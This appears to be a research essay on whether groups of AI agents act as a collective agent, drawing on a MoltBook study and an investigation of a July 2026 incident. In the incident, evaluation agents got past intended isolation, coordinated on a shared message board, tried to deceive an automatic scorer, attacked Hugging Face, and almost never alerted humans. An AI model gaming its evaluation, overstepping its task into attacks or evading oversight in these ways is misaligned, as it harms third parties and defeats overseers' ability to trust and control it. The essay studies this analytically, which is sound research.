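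Finally, the group might be trying to earn as many points as possible in total. Suppose everyone uses the old word, and the tester announces that matching on the new word now earns 200 points instead of 100. If an agent expects a fraction *p* of its partners to use the new word, it can expect 250*p* − 50 points from the new word and 100 − 150*p* from the old one, so it gains by switching only if *p* is above 37.5%. A single agent controlling the whole population would switch everyone at once. If the population stays with the old word, its members are probably stuck in the same way as the planner and the buyer with their out-of-date catalogue.

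Existing results don't show what would happen in the last two tests. But rewards for matching one partner at a time are enough to explain the conventions in the original games, without assuming a group goal.

### Two million agents and very little conversation

MoltBook is a social platform where over two million AI agents post, comment and vote. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether a large population with no imposed hierarchy or procedure develops collective intelligence, meaning that the group does better than its best member could alone.

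The study used probing agents, which looked like ordinary users but posted tasks with known answers. They did not steer the discussion that followed. The tasks had three tiers, each testing an ability that the tier above it requires.

| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts with no outside reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Answer a very hard exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
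| Information synthesis | Solve a school maths problem using facts from several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Basic interaction | Continue a sequence of numbers | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies followed the sequence |

On the exam questions, the platform's success rate was 0.14%, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone. Most of this gap arose because few questions received replies. On the 35 that did, the discussions got 3 right and the two models got 5 and 7, but this sample is too small to show much about how well the agents reason together. Results on the maths problems suggest that agents can combine information from others but seldom try to.

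The lack of engagement seen in the test also appeared in ordinary posts. Li and colleagues found that popular posts attracted more replies but hardly any back-and-forth. They conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence.

This is only indirect evidence about collective agency. The agents might ignore maths problems because they are busy with something else, and they might influence each other by reading and voting without replying. Still, agents that rarely respond to each other would find it hard to divide up work or compensate for a member that fails. A probe for collective agency would change something the agents might jointly care about. For example, the platform could start hiding long posts in one section, and the tester could see whether agents there work together to get around the change or each write shorter posts.

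### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, a much smaller population behaved very differently. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

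The fullest account of how they worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned. They left most of the analysis to AI agents because there was far too much for three people to read. METR warns that the agents used for the analysis may have exaggerated how coordinated the activity was.

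### A common aim

The test's developers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Such an agent could pass only by deceiving the automatic scorer, and a general method of deceiving it would help all the others too. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for such a method. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal answers.

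METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. But even if 97 agents wanted the same thing, it doesn't follow that the group wanted it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and they had similar tasks, so they would probably have had this motive without exchanging any messages.

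The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As in the reply to Moen's argument, an observer could have predicted the group's behaviour from its records, but not by assuming that it knew the facts. However, each agent that read the board held the same belief, so the observer could have predicted the agents one by one equally well.

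### Division of labour

The agents coordinated their work as well as pursuing the same thing in parallel. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Others recruited volunteers, looked after shared files, or specialised in one part of the attack. Several agents acted as coordinators, so the explanation that a single member directs the rest doesn't fit this group.

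The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could declare a "hold" to stop others from changing something, or veto a proposal. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding just as the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. A tester would hope to see a collective agent compensate for a missing member in this way.

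In other cases the rules failed. Agents ignored holds and undid each other's work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. They eventually began signing messages cryptographically, after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These failures don't rule out a collective agent, since companies have similar problems. The division of labour doesn't establish one either, because separate agents can also share out the work on a project when each expects to benefit from it.

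### Sacrifice and dissent

The strongest evidence for a common goal is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR noticed hardly any explicit trading of favours, and no sign that agents left the useful work to others while they concentrated on their own tasks.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose, though. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets, and several volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances of passing. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A collective agent would also sacrifice its least valuable members first, so these cases fit both explanations.

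Cases where an agent did have something to lose are more revealing. One agent had proposed a type of experiment that could inform the whole board, then cancelled its own experiment just before submitting its task. It reasoned that the experiment might carry a risk of over 20% and would help only in the unlikely event that its existing approach failed. An agent acting for the group would have put more weight on what hundreds of others could learn. But this is a single case, and METR also found agents that helped others at some disadvantage to themselves and called this altruistic.

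Open dissent was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few changed course. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

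Such uniformity among so many copies of one model is weak evidence of a common will. Messages from other agents may also have contributed to it, since one researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents.

### Did the effort outlast its members?

Some of the work outlasted the agents that started it. The agent that founded the message board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and this new agent became the coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments. After the period METR studied, another wave of agents found the board and adopted its system of signatures.

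Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. This may mean that the group depended on its coordinators, but activity could also have fallen because fewer agents were left and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. By the next day another agent had become an important coordinator. It would help to know whether this agent took up its predecessors' unfinished plans or started its own.

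Over a longer period, a habit stored in a model's weights can lead agents to form similar groups repeatedly, even if no plan or agreement survives from one group to the next. OpenAI reports that agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in May. In early July it took the system they were using offline, and the replacement contained none of the old messages. Agents built a new message board on 8 July. They had trained while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned to look for such a channel.

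### One collective agent or many similar ones?

On present evidence, the incident looks more like many similar agents with the same motive and a shared message board than like one collective agent. Each member had a reason to understand the scorer because of its own task, and the board let them share the work. Their willingness to make sacrifices suggests that many also gave some weight to each other's success. Some smaller teams may have come closer to acting as one agent than the whole population did.

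Investigators could test this further with the existing records. Some agents on the board may have had tasks they could pass honestly, so investigators could compare them with the agents that couldn't. If both groups worked equally hard on deceiving the scorer, concern for their own scores would be a poor explanation. The sudden stop on 12 July is also useful because METR thinks something outside the agents' control caused it. Investigators could check whether survivors that had lost a coordinator continued its projects, took new assignments or returned to their own tasks. Counting messages per surviving agent would account for the smaller population. Investigators should also check a random sample of the records by hand, given the doubts about the AI analysis.

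A tester could go further by recreating the situation in a sealed simulation with harmless puzzles, some of them impossible, and a message board that the agents are allowed to use.

| What the tester does | One collective agent | Many similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tells some agents that they have already passed | They continue working for the others | Most of them stop |
| Stops a coordinator at random | Others complete its plans if these still help the group | Others continue only with what helps their own tasks |
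| Announces that only the group's total score counts, then that only individual scores count | Behaviour hardly changes | Agents share much less under individual scoring |

Running the same agents without a board would show how many pursue the aim on their own. The tester could also give newcomers a saved copy of an old board, where nobody can reply. If they start working on the board's projects, reading the messages is enough to recruit them.

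The tester could also measure how much the agents care about each other. Suppose an agent with a good chance of passing can give up some of that chance to raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each, a total gain of 100 points. An agent that cares only about itself will give up nothing, while one that wants as many agents as possible to pass will give up all of its chance if necessary. If an agent will give up at most 10 points, it gives the others' success about a tenth of the weight it gives its own.
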